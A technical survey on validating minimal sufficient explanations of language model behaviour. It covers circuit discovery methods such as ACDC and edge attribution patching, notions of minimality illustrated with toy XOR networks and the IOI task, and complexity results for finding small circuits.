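# Validating Minimal Sufficient Explanations of Language Model Behaviour

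## What a minimal sufficient explanation is

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a score to every possible next word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how the network's internal computations produce those scores. Some of its methods look for a *minimal sufficient explanation* of a behaviour, which is the smallest collection of internal parts that still produces the behaviour when nothing else in the network contributes. Researchers also apply the idea to prompts, looking for the few words that determine the model's answer. Minimal explanations are useful because people can study a couple of dozen parts closely, but not a whole network. However, a set of parts can be enough to produce a behaviour without being what the model normally uses to produce it. Validation means finding out how much the sufficient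 parts differ from the ones the model normally uses in a given case.

### Models, tasks and a running example

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each layer then adds to these vectors using several attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

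Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds the other. Every head and MLP layer adds its output to the same running sum, so a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP in layer 5 directly, and there are far more edges than nodes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this graph for GPT-2 small that has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Much of this research still uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. A *component* is any part that an experimenter can keep or remove, such as a neuron, head, MLP layer or edge. A *circuit* is a subgraph of components that someone proposes as the explanation of one behaviour.

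The behaviour also needs a precise definition. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a task as a set of prompts with their correct answers, plus a score, computed from the model's logits, that measures how well the model did.

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The model should favour "Mary" over "John", because John is the one doing the giving. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the task for GPT-2 small and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name beat the other one 99.3% of the time.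 (A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

The choice of score matters even for something this simple. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%. This is probably lower than the accuracy measured by logit difference because it counts a failure whenever a third token ranks first, whereas the logit difference compares only the two names. Wang and colleagues found that the correct name gets only 49% of the probability on average.

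They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a final group, the *name mover heads*, copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they *ablated* the other heads, meaning they replaced those heads' activations with other values, in this case averages. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

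### Sufficient sets of components and of tokens

The same kind of experiment tests whether a set S of components is sufficient. We run the model on the task's prompts, letting the members of S compute as usual and replacing every other component's activation with a substitute value. (Different substitutes can give quite different results.) We then compare the output with the full model's to get a *sufficiency score*. If the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, S is a sufficient set.

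"Everything else" means every other component on the experimenter's list. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, and when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads are enough given the MLPs, and the 87% measures the performance of the heads and MLPs together.

When the explanation is a set of input tokens, we test it by changing the prompt and leaving the model intact. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) keeps the tokens in S, replaces the others with an uninformative average value, and checks whether the model's confidence in its original decision still reaches a threshold. Another approach replaces the remaining tokens with different words. In the IOI prompt, one might hold "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" fixed, make swaps such as "orange" for "apple" and "swim" for "walk",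 and count how often the model still prefers "Mary". The altered prompts form a *neighbourhood* of the original, and the *precision* of the explanation is the share of them on which the output stays the same. With a threshold of 0.9, the answer must stay the same on at least 900 of 1,000 altered prompts. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) shows that precision is a probability of sufficiency, which is the chance of the outcome given that the explanation's conditions hold. The strictest version, used in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible change to the remaining features.

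Components and tokens lead to the same optimisation problem. Write U for all the components, or all the tokens of the prompt, and τ for the threshold:

$$\text{find } S \subseteq U \text{ with the smallest } |S| \text{ such that } \text{score}(S) \ge \tau.$$

Without a size requirement, the problem would be trivial, because the whole network is always a sufficient circuit for its own behaviour (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*). The formula requires the smallest possible set, but practical searches usually use a weaker criterion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal.

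A circuit is a candidate explanation of how the model works inside, while a set of tokens can at best identify the information that the model's decision rests on. Carter and colleagues say explicitly that their method is not meant to summarise the model's internal operations.

### Why "enough" differs from "needed" and from "everything"

Suppose a model has two routes to the answer "Mary". Component A1 finds the repeated name and passes the result to A2, which outputs the other name. B1 and B2 do the same in parallel. The model answers "Mary" if either route works. Wang and colleagues use a model with this structure to explain their criteria.

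| Set | Keep only this set | Remove only this set | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | "Mary" | "Mary" | yes | no | no |
| A1, B1 | fails | fails | no | yes | no |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | "Mary" | fails | yes | yes | yes |

Route A can produce the answer alone, but it is not necessary because route B can also produce it. Removing A1 and B1 together breaks both routes, so that pair is necessary, but it cannot produce an answer by itself. Only the four components together are *complete*, meaning they include everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups.

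A search for the smallest sufficient set will return either A1 and A2 or B1 and B2, never all four, so requiring the smallest set discards half of what the model does. The explanation is also not *identifiable*, because two different sets satisfy the criteria equally well. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as the components that all the answers share, but looking for those does not help here because the two answers share none.

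Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They called these *backup name mover heads* and added eight of them to the circuit. They also built a cruder circuit without the backups and without certain heads that push against the correct answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. By sufficiency alone, the cruder circuit is better, although it omits backup heads that can demonstrably produce the behaviour.

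Carter and colleagues examined a beer review for which a neural network predicted a positive aroma rating. They found three non-overlapping groups of words in the review, each sufficient for that prediction.

Completeness would be the most informative of the three properties, and Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that it implies both sufficiency and necessity. They also explain that researchers often settle for those weaker properties because a full check of completeness requires testing every combination of components. A backup component may become active only after a particular combination of others has been removed, and even a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets.

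### One prompt or many

An explanation is *local* if it covers one prompt and *global* if it covers a distribution of prompts. (The "local" in "locally minimal" is unrelated.) Adolfi and colleagues instead count any finite set of known inputs as local and reserve "global" for all possible inputs. No experiment on a language model can meet that global standard by testing prompts one at a time.

IOI as a task is global, covering prompts that vary in template and in the order of the names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) separates prompts in which the indirect object comes first, as Mary does in the running example, from those in which the subject does. The usual way to get one circuit from such a collection is to average. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes measuring each component's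 effect on each prompt, taking the mean over the dataset, and selecting the components with high scores.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits that score well over a whole population of prompts can still score very differently from one prompt to the next. It argues that most of this variation is harmless, since extremely poor scores often come from the way the score is defined. A more serious finding is that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A single IOI circuit may therefore be a blend of several, and the circuit for "When Mary and John went for a walk" may not be the circuit for a rewording of it.

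Moving from one input to all of them can also remove ambiguity, at least for input features. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. On the input (1, 1), fixing either feature guarantees the output, so there are two minimal local explanations. A single set that works on every input must contain both features, because fixing x₁ alone is not enough on (0, 1) and fixing x₂ alone is not enough on (1, 0). Bassan and colleagues prove that, for classifiers under their strict definition, the minimal global set is unique, whereas a single input can have exponentially many minimal local sets. The same is not true of circuits. Two redundant groups of heads may both be active on every prompt, in which case adding more prompts will not force the explanation to include both.

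### What a validation may be asked to support

"This small set explains the behaviour" can mean at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. The set reproduces the model's output on the inputs that the researchers tested.
2. It also reproduces the output on inputs they did not test.
3. Nothing in the set is superfluous.
4. The set is the mechanism: the model produces the behaviour by means of these parts, working as the explanation describes.

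The claims are ordered by how much evidence they require. They do not form a chain of logical implication, since a set can have no unnecessary members on the tested prompts and still fail on new ones.

Running the circuit and comparing its output with the model's shows whether it reproduces that output on the tested inputs. The 87% for IOI is such a result. Because Wang and colleagues drew their prompts at random, the figure should also hold for new prompts from the same 15 templates, but it gives much less reason to expect the same for other phrasings. Hadad and colleagues warn that agreement on a finite set of points can break under small changes to the input. In their experiments on image models, such changes did break circuits based only on sampled inputs.

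Even published circuits often contain superfluous parts. Shi and colleagues examined four transformer circuits and found that they could remove 20% of the edges from each of two with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

People usually want the claim about mechanism, and it can fail even when the other three hold. Route A in the toy model reproduces every output and contains nothing idle, but it is only half of the mechanism. Backup heads can cause a worse failure. A search that happened to ablate the regular name movers and keep their backups could return a small set that scores well *because* of the ablation, even though its heads do little of the copying when the model runs normally. For a set of tokens, the corresponding claim is the more modest one that the model really relies on those words.

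Much of the literature, including Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, uses "faithfulness" to mean reproducing the model's output. Shi and colleagues' faithfulness metric measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. Méloux and colleagues list faithfulness and sufficiency as separate criteria, and define sufficiency as the isolated circuit's ability to reproduce the behaviour. Rai and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the performance gap is small, and a feature faithful if it truly exists in the model's representation.

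From here on, a "sufficiency score" measures how closely the kept set reproduces the full model's output, and "faithfulness" means that an explanation correctly describes how the model produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues report the IOI circuit's 87% as faithfulness, but under these definitions it is a sufficiency score, and whether the circuit is faithful remains open.

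## How the search works and what kind of minimality it reaches

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Any subset of them could be the circuit, so nobody tests them all to find a minimal sufficient set. A search moves from one subset to another and stops when the kind of move it uses no longer helps. A published circuit is therefore minimal only relative to the moves that the search tried.

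### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define four kinds, from weakest to strongest. A sufficient set is:

- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one member whose removal makes it insufficient (a notion that comes from Adolfi and colleagues);
- *locally minimal* if removing any single member makes it insufficient;
- *subset-minimal* if removing any group of members, large or small, makes it insufficient;
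- *smallest possible* if no sufficient set anywhere in the model has fewer members (Hadad and colleagues' term is "cardinally minimal").

A set that meets one of these definitions also meets all the weaker ones.

They illustrate the definitions with a toy network of six nodes. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines its nodes with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. Two equal values therefore cancel out. The nodes compute

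$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. Removing a node means leaving it out of the XOR, and a set of nodes is sufficient only if its XOR equals x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Set | Why it outputs x₂ | What can still go | Strongest kind it meets |
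|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | both pairs cancel and v₆ is 0 | v₆, or a cancelling pair | quasi-minimal |
| v₁ to v₅ | both pairs cancel | no single node, but a cancelling pair | locally minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ | no single node, but v₂ and v₃ together | locally minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) | nothing | subset-minimal |
| v₁ | x₂ | nothing | smallest possible |

Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, …, v₅} as only quasi-minimal. It is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ leaves a constant 0, but it is also locally minimal by their own definition. Removing v₂ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, removing v₄ leaves x₁, and removing v₃ or v₅ has the corresponding effects. The full network is a better example of a set that is only quasi-minimal, because v₆ can be removed but v₁ cannot.

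Suppose a search starts from all six nodes and deletes them one at a time. It can delete v₆, but then it is stuck at five nodes whatever order it tries, even though v₁ alone would have been enough.

### Deleting from the full model

The best-known circuit search works by this kind of deletion. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It needs each prompt in two versions, an ordinary one and a "corrupted" one on which the behaviour is absent. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

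1. Start with every edge in the circuit, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, while keeping all earlier deletions in force.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.
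4. If the removal raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

The threshold limits how much each deletion may add to the divergence, but not the total. With τ = 0.001, 30,000 deletions could in principle add up to a divergence of nearly 30. The finished circuit therefore needs a separate measurement before anyone can call it sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC with a safer rule, which deletes an edge only if the divergence of the whole remaining circuit stays below τ.

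ACDC tries each edge only once, so it can keep an edge that later deletions make superfluous. For a single pass with a fixed sufficiency test, Hadad and colleagues prove only that the search goes through a quasi-minimal set at some point. If the search repeats its passes until a full pass deletes nothing, the result is locally minimal. Conmy and colleagues worked from later layers to earlier ones, and report one case in which the order of deletion affected the results.

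### Ranking components by their estimated effect

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tries. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all edges together, using one forward run on each version of the prompt and one backward run to compute gradients. For an edge from u to v, Hanna and colleagues write the estimate as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

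Here z_u is the output of u on the ordinary prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss L (the negated task score) changes with the input to v.

The estimate goes wrong where the score is flat. Suppose a model's score equals z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and z is 3 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corruption lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. Hanna and colleagues' variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the ordinary input. They use five steps, which here are the points 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is less than the true drop of 1, but it does show that the component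 has an effect.

The researcher then keeps the top n edges, or builds a circuit greedily from the scores, and discards nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, this last step deleted EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely. EAP-IG avoided this because it gave a high score to the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance by logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

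The gap can be much larger. In models above 160 million parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. This is probably because ACDC checks the whole circuit after every deletion, whereas a ranking combines effects estimated separately. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) likewise attributes EAP's tendency to miss interactions between components to its linear approximation.

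Redundancy is a particular problem for rankings. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with words instead of edges. In "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing either "doctor" or "patient" alone changes the output little, because each implies the other. When the words are scored separately, both therefore look unimportant and "his" scores highest, so a ranking could discard both. A deletion search would drop one and then keep the other, because removing both would change the output too much. The IOI name mover heads and their backups pose the same problem.

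If a researcher adds components one at a time in ranked order and stops at the first set that reaches the threshold, the last component added is indispensable to that set, because the set without it fell short. This guarantees only that the set is quasi-minimal. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes in steps of 10 up to 100 edges and in steps of 100 after that, which does not guarantee even quasi-minimality.

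Some methods instead learn which components to keep. Conmy and colleagues also tested subnetwork probing, which gives each component a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks to preserve the output while keeping few components. After training, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The training favours small circuits, but the method never tests whether any particular component of the circuit could be removed.

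### Adding members until the threshold is met

A search can also start from the empty set, add components until the score reaches the threshold, and then try to delete each member, because early additions may turn out to be unnecessary. In the XOR network, adding v₆ and then v₁ gives a sufficient set, and pruning then removes v₆. But if the search adds v₂, v₁ and v₃ in that order, the set first becomes sufficient at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, and pruning one node at a time cannot make it smaller. With repeated pruning passes, this method also guarantees local minimality.

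Choosing what to add next is also difficult. Alone, v₂ and v₄ each match the network on only two of the four inputs, no better than a constant 0, so a greedy search gains nothing by adding either one first, even though together they are sufficient. Carter and colleagues prefer to search backwards because a backward search always tests the remaining features jointly, which makes it better at detecting such interactions.

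Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, explains individual predictions by starting from an empty rule and adding conditions such as "the word *not* is present". At each step it estimates the precision of candidate rules by sampling altered inputs, and keeps several of the best. Among rules that reach the required precision, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs. Short rules tend to apply more widely, so Anchors tends to select them, but it does not prove that no shorter rule would reach the required precision.

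### Backward selection and chunk deletion for prompts

Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient input subsets has two stages. The first masks tokens one at a time, always choosing the token whose masking leaves the model's confidence highest, and records the order until all are masked. The second restores the tokens in reverse order and stops as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold. To find further explanations of the same decision, the method masks the set it has found and repeats the search on the remaining tokens.

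The first stage continues after the confidence drops below the threshold, because the confidence may recover. In the XOR network, masking v₂ changes the output and then masking v₃ restores it, so a search that stopped at the first failure would miss the smaller set.

Carter and colleagues ask for subset-minimality but prove only local minimality, which means that no single token can be removed from the returned set while keeping it sufficient. Suppose one token could be removed. The first stage always removes the token whose loss lowers the model's score least, so its next step from that set would have produced a smaller sufficient set. The second stage would then have stopped at that smaller set or earlier, instead of returning the larger one.

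*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies deletion to the prompts of current language models. It uses delta debugging, a software-testing technique that shrinks an input while preserving a chosen behaviour. The search cuts the text into two pieces and tests whether either piece is enough alone. If neither is, it tries deleting each piece, and if that fails too, it cuts the text more finely. It stops when no single remaining unit can be deleted without losing the behaviour, so the result is again locally minimal.

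Removing several units at once can avoid some of the sets where one-at-a-time deletion gets stuck. On the XOR network, the first half {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes immediately and the search soon reaches {v₁}. But with the nodes in the order v₁, v₂, v₄, v₃, v₅, v₆, it ends at {v₃, v₅}, which is subset-minimal but not the smallest possible.

Alfageeh and colleagues minimised 1,749 characters of worked examples that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the original formulas for two test inquiries, and did so again when the test was repeated. Across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two sampling settings, they could delete 65.3% of the text on average. The models mostly needed the identifiers and logical expressions, not the prose.

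The amount deleted ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the minimal prompt depends heavily on the model. Local minimality means only that each remaining piece is needed as long as all the others stay. A quite different and shorter selection might also work. Alfageeh and colleagues call what remains indispensable, which is a stronger claim than local minimality supports.

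### Monotone criteria

One-at-a-time deletion gets stuck in the XOR network because the sufficiency test is not *monotone*. A test is monotone if any set that passes it still passes after other components are added. In the XOR network, {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and fails, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes.

With a monotone test, a single pass of deletion reaches a subset-minimal set. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the search returns C, but a smaller set C′ inside C is also sufficient. Then some component c is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to delete c, the set it tested still contained all of C′. Because C′ passes and the test is monotone, that larger set must have passed too. The search would therefore have deleted c, which contradicts c being in C.

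Even when the test is monotone, the search can end with a set that is larger than necessary. Suppose a set passes whenever it contains a, or contains both b and c. A search that tries to delete a first ends with {b, c}, while one that tries to delete b first ends with the smaller set {a}.

Under the strictest criterion for input features, no change to the free features may alter the prediction. This criterion is monotone, because fixing another feature only reduces the number of changes to consider. A subset-minimal set of fixed features that meets it is called an *abductive explanation*. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute one by writing the whole model as logical or arithmetic constraints. For each feature in turn, a solver looks for an input that agrees with the other fixed features but gets a different prediction.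 If no such input exists, the search frees the feature permanently.

Their example is a function of two integers that outputs 2 if both are zero or negative and 1 otherwise. On the input (3, 2), either value alone guarantees the output 1, so the search returns whichever value it tries to delete second.

Ignatiev and colleagues find the smallest possible explanation by using the solver's counterexamples. Each counterexample changes a group of features, and any valid explanation must fix at least one of them. The algorithm proposes the smallest set that includes a feature from every group found so far, and the solver tests it. If the test fails, the new counterexample adds another group. The first set to pass is the smallest possible explanation, because every valid explanation must also include a feature from each group and so cannot be smaller.

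Hadad and colleagues apply both ideas to circuits. Their test is monotone when it requires the circuit to match the model for every input in a region and every replacement value that inputs from a region at least as wide can produce. This assumes that activations from different inputs can be combined freely. They ran the test on a 31-neuron network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and note that transformers are still very hard to verify with existing tools.

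When the required precision is below 100%, sufficiency is no longer monotonic, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example of a classifier with five features, each 0 or 1, and weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1. It outputs 1 if the weighted total is at least 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6. If we fix the first feature and draw the others at random, the output stays the same half the time. If we also fix the second feature at its value of 0, the share falls to 3/8, because that feature can no longer add 1 to the total. At a required precision of 50%, the first feature is therefore sufficient alone but not together with the second.

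The size of the smallest set can also depend sharply on the threshold. In another of their examples, with 1,000 features, guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing 251 of them, while a precision of 0.999999 requires fixing only one.

The usual ablation scores for circuits need not be monotone either, because some components make the correct answer less likely. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a small network that adds ReLU(x), subtracts ReLU(x) and adds x, where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, the x term alone gives the right output. But deleting just one of the ReLU terms leaves the other uncancelled and changes the output, so a search that deletes one component at a time keeps all three.

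The IOI circuit is a similar case. The cruder version, which lacks the backup heads and the opposing heads, came closer to the full model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit did, so with a suitably placed threshold the cruder circuit would pass and the 26-head circuit would fail.

The search also tends to remove components that work against the answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with logit difference as the score, it recovered none of the heads that do this. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect so that harmful edges can also enter the circuit. They point out that choosing only the most helpful edges would produce a circuit that performs better on the task but omits components that significantly affect the model's behaviour.

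## Checking that the search can succeed

A search program nearly always returns some set, even when none of the sets it could return is sufficient. A few measurements detect this, and most of them need very little compute compared with the search.

### Scoring the full pool and the empty set

Before searching, a researcher should score the full pool of candidates and the empty set, using the same prompts, threshold and replacement values as the search. The full pool should pass and the empty set should fail.

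When the pool is the whole network and the score compares a circuit with the model's own output, the full pool passes automatically because the ablation replaces nothing, so a failure means the ablation code has a bug. The check is more informative when the threshold is for task performance. GPT-2 small ranks the right name first on only 79.7% of IOI prompts, so the full model would fail a threshold of 90% accuracy. A circuit might still reach 90% by omitting heads that make the right name less likely, but it would explain a behaviour that the model does not have.

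A preselected pool can easily fail the test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, preselected groups of 12 neurons and tested whether overwriting them changed a model's answer. In 4 of 32 cases, the whole group and all of its subsets failed. If the test is monotone, a failure of the full pool proves that no subset can pass. Otherwise, the failure is only a warning, because a subset may still pass. In the XOR network, for example, {v₁, v₂} fails although {v₁} passes.

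If the empty set passes the sufficiency test, it is the smallest sufficient set, and it explains nothing. Suppose the required precision is 0.9 and a classifier calls a review positive. If the classifier also calls 92% of the review's altered versions positive when no word is held fixed, the empty set passes. Either the threshold is too low or the alterations are too mild. Hadad and colleagues had a similar case with an image classifier. The circuit passed their sufficiency test whatever the search removed, so the search deleted every neuron, and they excluded the resulting empty circuit from their results.

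### Re-scoring the returned set

If the full pool passes, a search that keeps adding components will eventually find a set that passes, at the latest when it has added them all. But many searches have a size limit or stop when no single addition improves the score, so they can fail even when the full pool passes. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₄ help only as a pair, so a search of the pool {v₂, v₄} that requires each addition to improve the score stops immediately and returns the empty set. This failure will go unnoticed unless the program compares the final score with the threshold.

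A deletion search can end with a set that fails, even though it starts from one that passes. The small losses that ACDC accepts can add up, and rounding trained masks to 0 or 1 changes the circuit. The remedy is to run the final set again from scratch and report its score next to the threshold. Near the threshold, numerical rounding error can decide whether the set passes. Yavuz found that scores of the same subset could differ by up to 0.5 logits when the batch size and method of computation changed.

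### Counting the evaluations

The number of sets that a search tests limits what it can guarantee. One evaluation scores one candidate set on all the prompts. Hadad and colleagues give the order of growth in evaluations for three deletion searches on a graph of n components. The last column applies their counts to the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

| Search | Guarantee | Evaluations | For 32,491 edges |
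|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | returns a quasi-minimal set | about log₂ n | 15 |
| One deletion pass | goes through a quasi-minimal set | n | 32,491 |
| Passes repeated until nothing changes | returns a locally minimal set | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 527,848,786 |

At a tenth of a second per evaluation, these come to 1.5 seconds, 54 minutes and 20 months.

The binary search, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced, puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining components pass, it removes more, and if they fail, it removes fewer. It keeps halving the gap between a number of removals that passes and a larger number that fails, until the two differ by one. The circuit cannot lose the one component that is removed in the failing case but kept in the passing one. The gap initially runs from removing nothing to removing everything, so the search works only if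 the full graph passes and the empty set fails.

Fifteen evaluations do not establish much. In the XOR network, removing v₁, v₂ and v₃ together fails, and so does removing v₁ alone. The binary search then stops and returns all six nodes, although it has shown only that v₁ cannot be removed from that set.

The 528 million evaluations are a worst case in which every pass deletes a single edge. If the first pass leaves 68 edges, as many as ACDC kept on the task of completing a year, all later passes together need at most 2,346 evaluations. In that case, reaching local minimality adds about 7% to the evaluations in the first pass, so there is little reason not to repeat the passes.

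The time each evaluation takes also varies. On Hadad and colleagues' digit classifier, a deletion pass took about 0.3 seconds when each test scored a few sample images. It took 612 seconds when each test required a proof that the circuit agreed with the model throughout a region around those images.

### Which problems are provably hard

None of these searches is certain to find the smallest possible circuit, and there may be no fast search that is. Adolfi and colleagues studied this question for multilayer perceptrons, networks built only from the kind of layers that transformers use as MLPs. They treat single neurons as the components, and count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

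Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is *NP-complete*, even for a single input. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof restates another hard problem as a circuit search: finding k people in a social network who are all friends with one another. It uses a neural network with one neuron per person and one per friendship, plus an input and an output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the circuit keeps both friends, and the output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are. For k = 3, the output needs three friendship neurons, which leaves three neurons for people in a circuit of eight. Three people can share three friendships only if they are all friends, so an eight-neuron sufficient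 circuit exists exactly when the social network contains three mutual friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find large groups of mutual friends, for which nobody has a polynomial-time method. The network in the proof has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

Adolfi and colleagues classify many such problems, including these:

| Problem | For one input | For all possible inputs |
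|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder still) |
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit | hard to approximate | hard to approximate |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

The difference between the columns arises because even checking a proposed circuit is hard when it must match the model on every possible input.

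"Hard to approximate" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and none can be tuned to come within any percentage we choose. These limits hold even if the algorithm may use randomness or be wrong on a small number of cases. All of this assumes standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. The results do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a circuit within some fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice as large.

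The hardness results also concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than the network in the proof. For example, redundancy could make sufficient circuits plentiful and so easier to find, although it would also leave more rival explanations. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against trained networks being easy in general. They see more promise in other routes, such as translating the single-input problem into a logic puzzle for SAT solvers, programs that often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Some problems also become tractable when a particular quantity stays small. For example, if a group is small, it is feasible to check whether the model keeps its output however many of the group's members are removed.

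Known structure can help a great deal, as an example with inputs instead of components shows. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that even a single deletion can be hard to check. Deciding whether a compactly described model ever needs a given input, across all combinations of the others, is coNP-complete. This means that one counterexample can quickly show that the input is needed, but there may be no short proof that it is not.

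Yet Simas could settle the question exactly for a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each, about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree, so each leaf allows certain values for each block and gives one prediction for all combinations of those values. If two leaves give different predictions but share a possible value for every retained block, the retained blocks are not enough. Simas could compare leaves instead of testing billions of images. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the prediction on the 510 held-out images, but preserving it on all combinations required fifteen.

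### Measuring the distance from the smallest set

When the pool is small, we can test every subset. Ten components have 1,024 subsets and twelve have 4,096. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) scored every subset of several groups of seven to nine neurons, using 100 prompts for each group.

Enumeration also shows how well a search that needs fewer evaluations performs. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies networks whose wiring follows maps of biological brains, compared greedy deletion with full enumeration for ten components. Greedy deletion found the best answer in all 21 runs. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to large graphs or to language models. With many more components, even one greedy pass needed more evaluations than the study allowed in total. Enumeration also finds only the best set within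 the pool it searches, and a smaller one may exist outside it.

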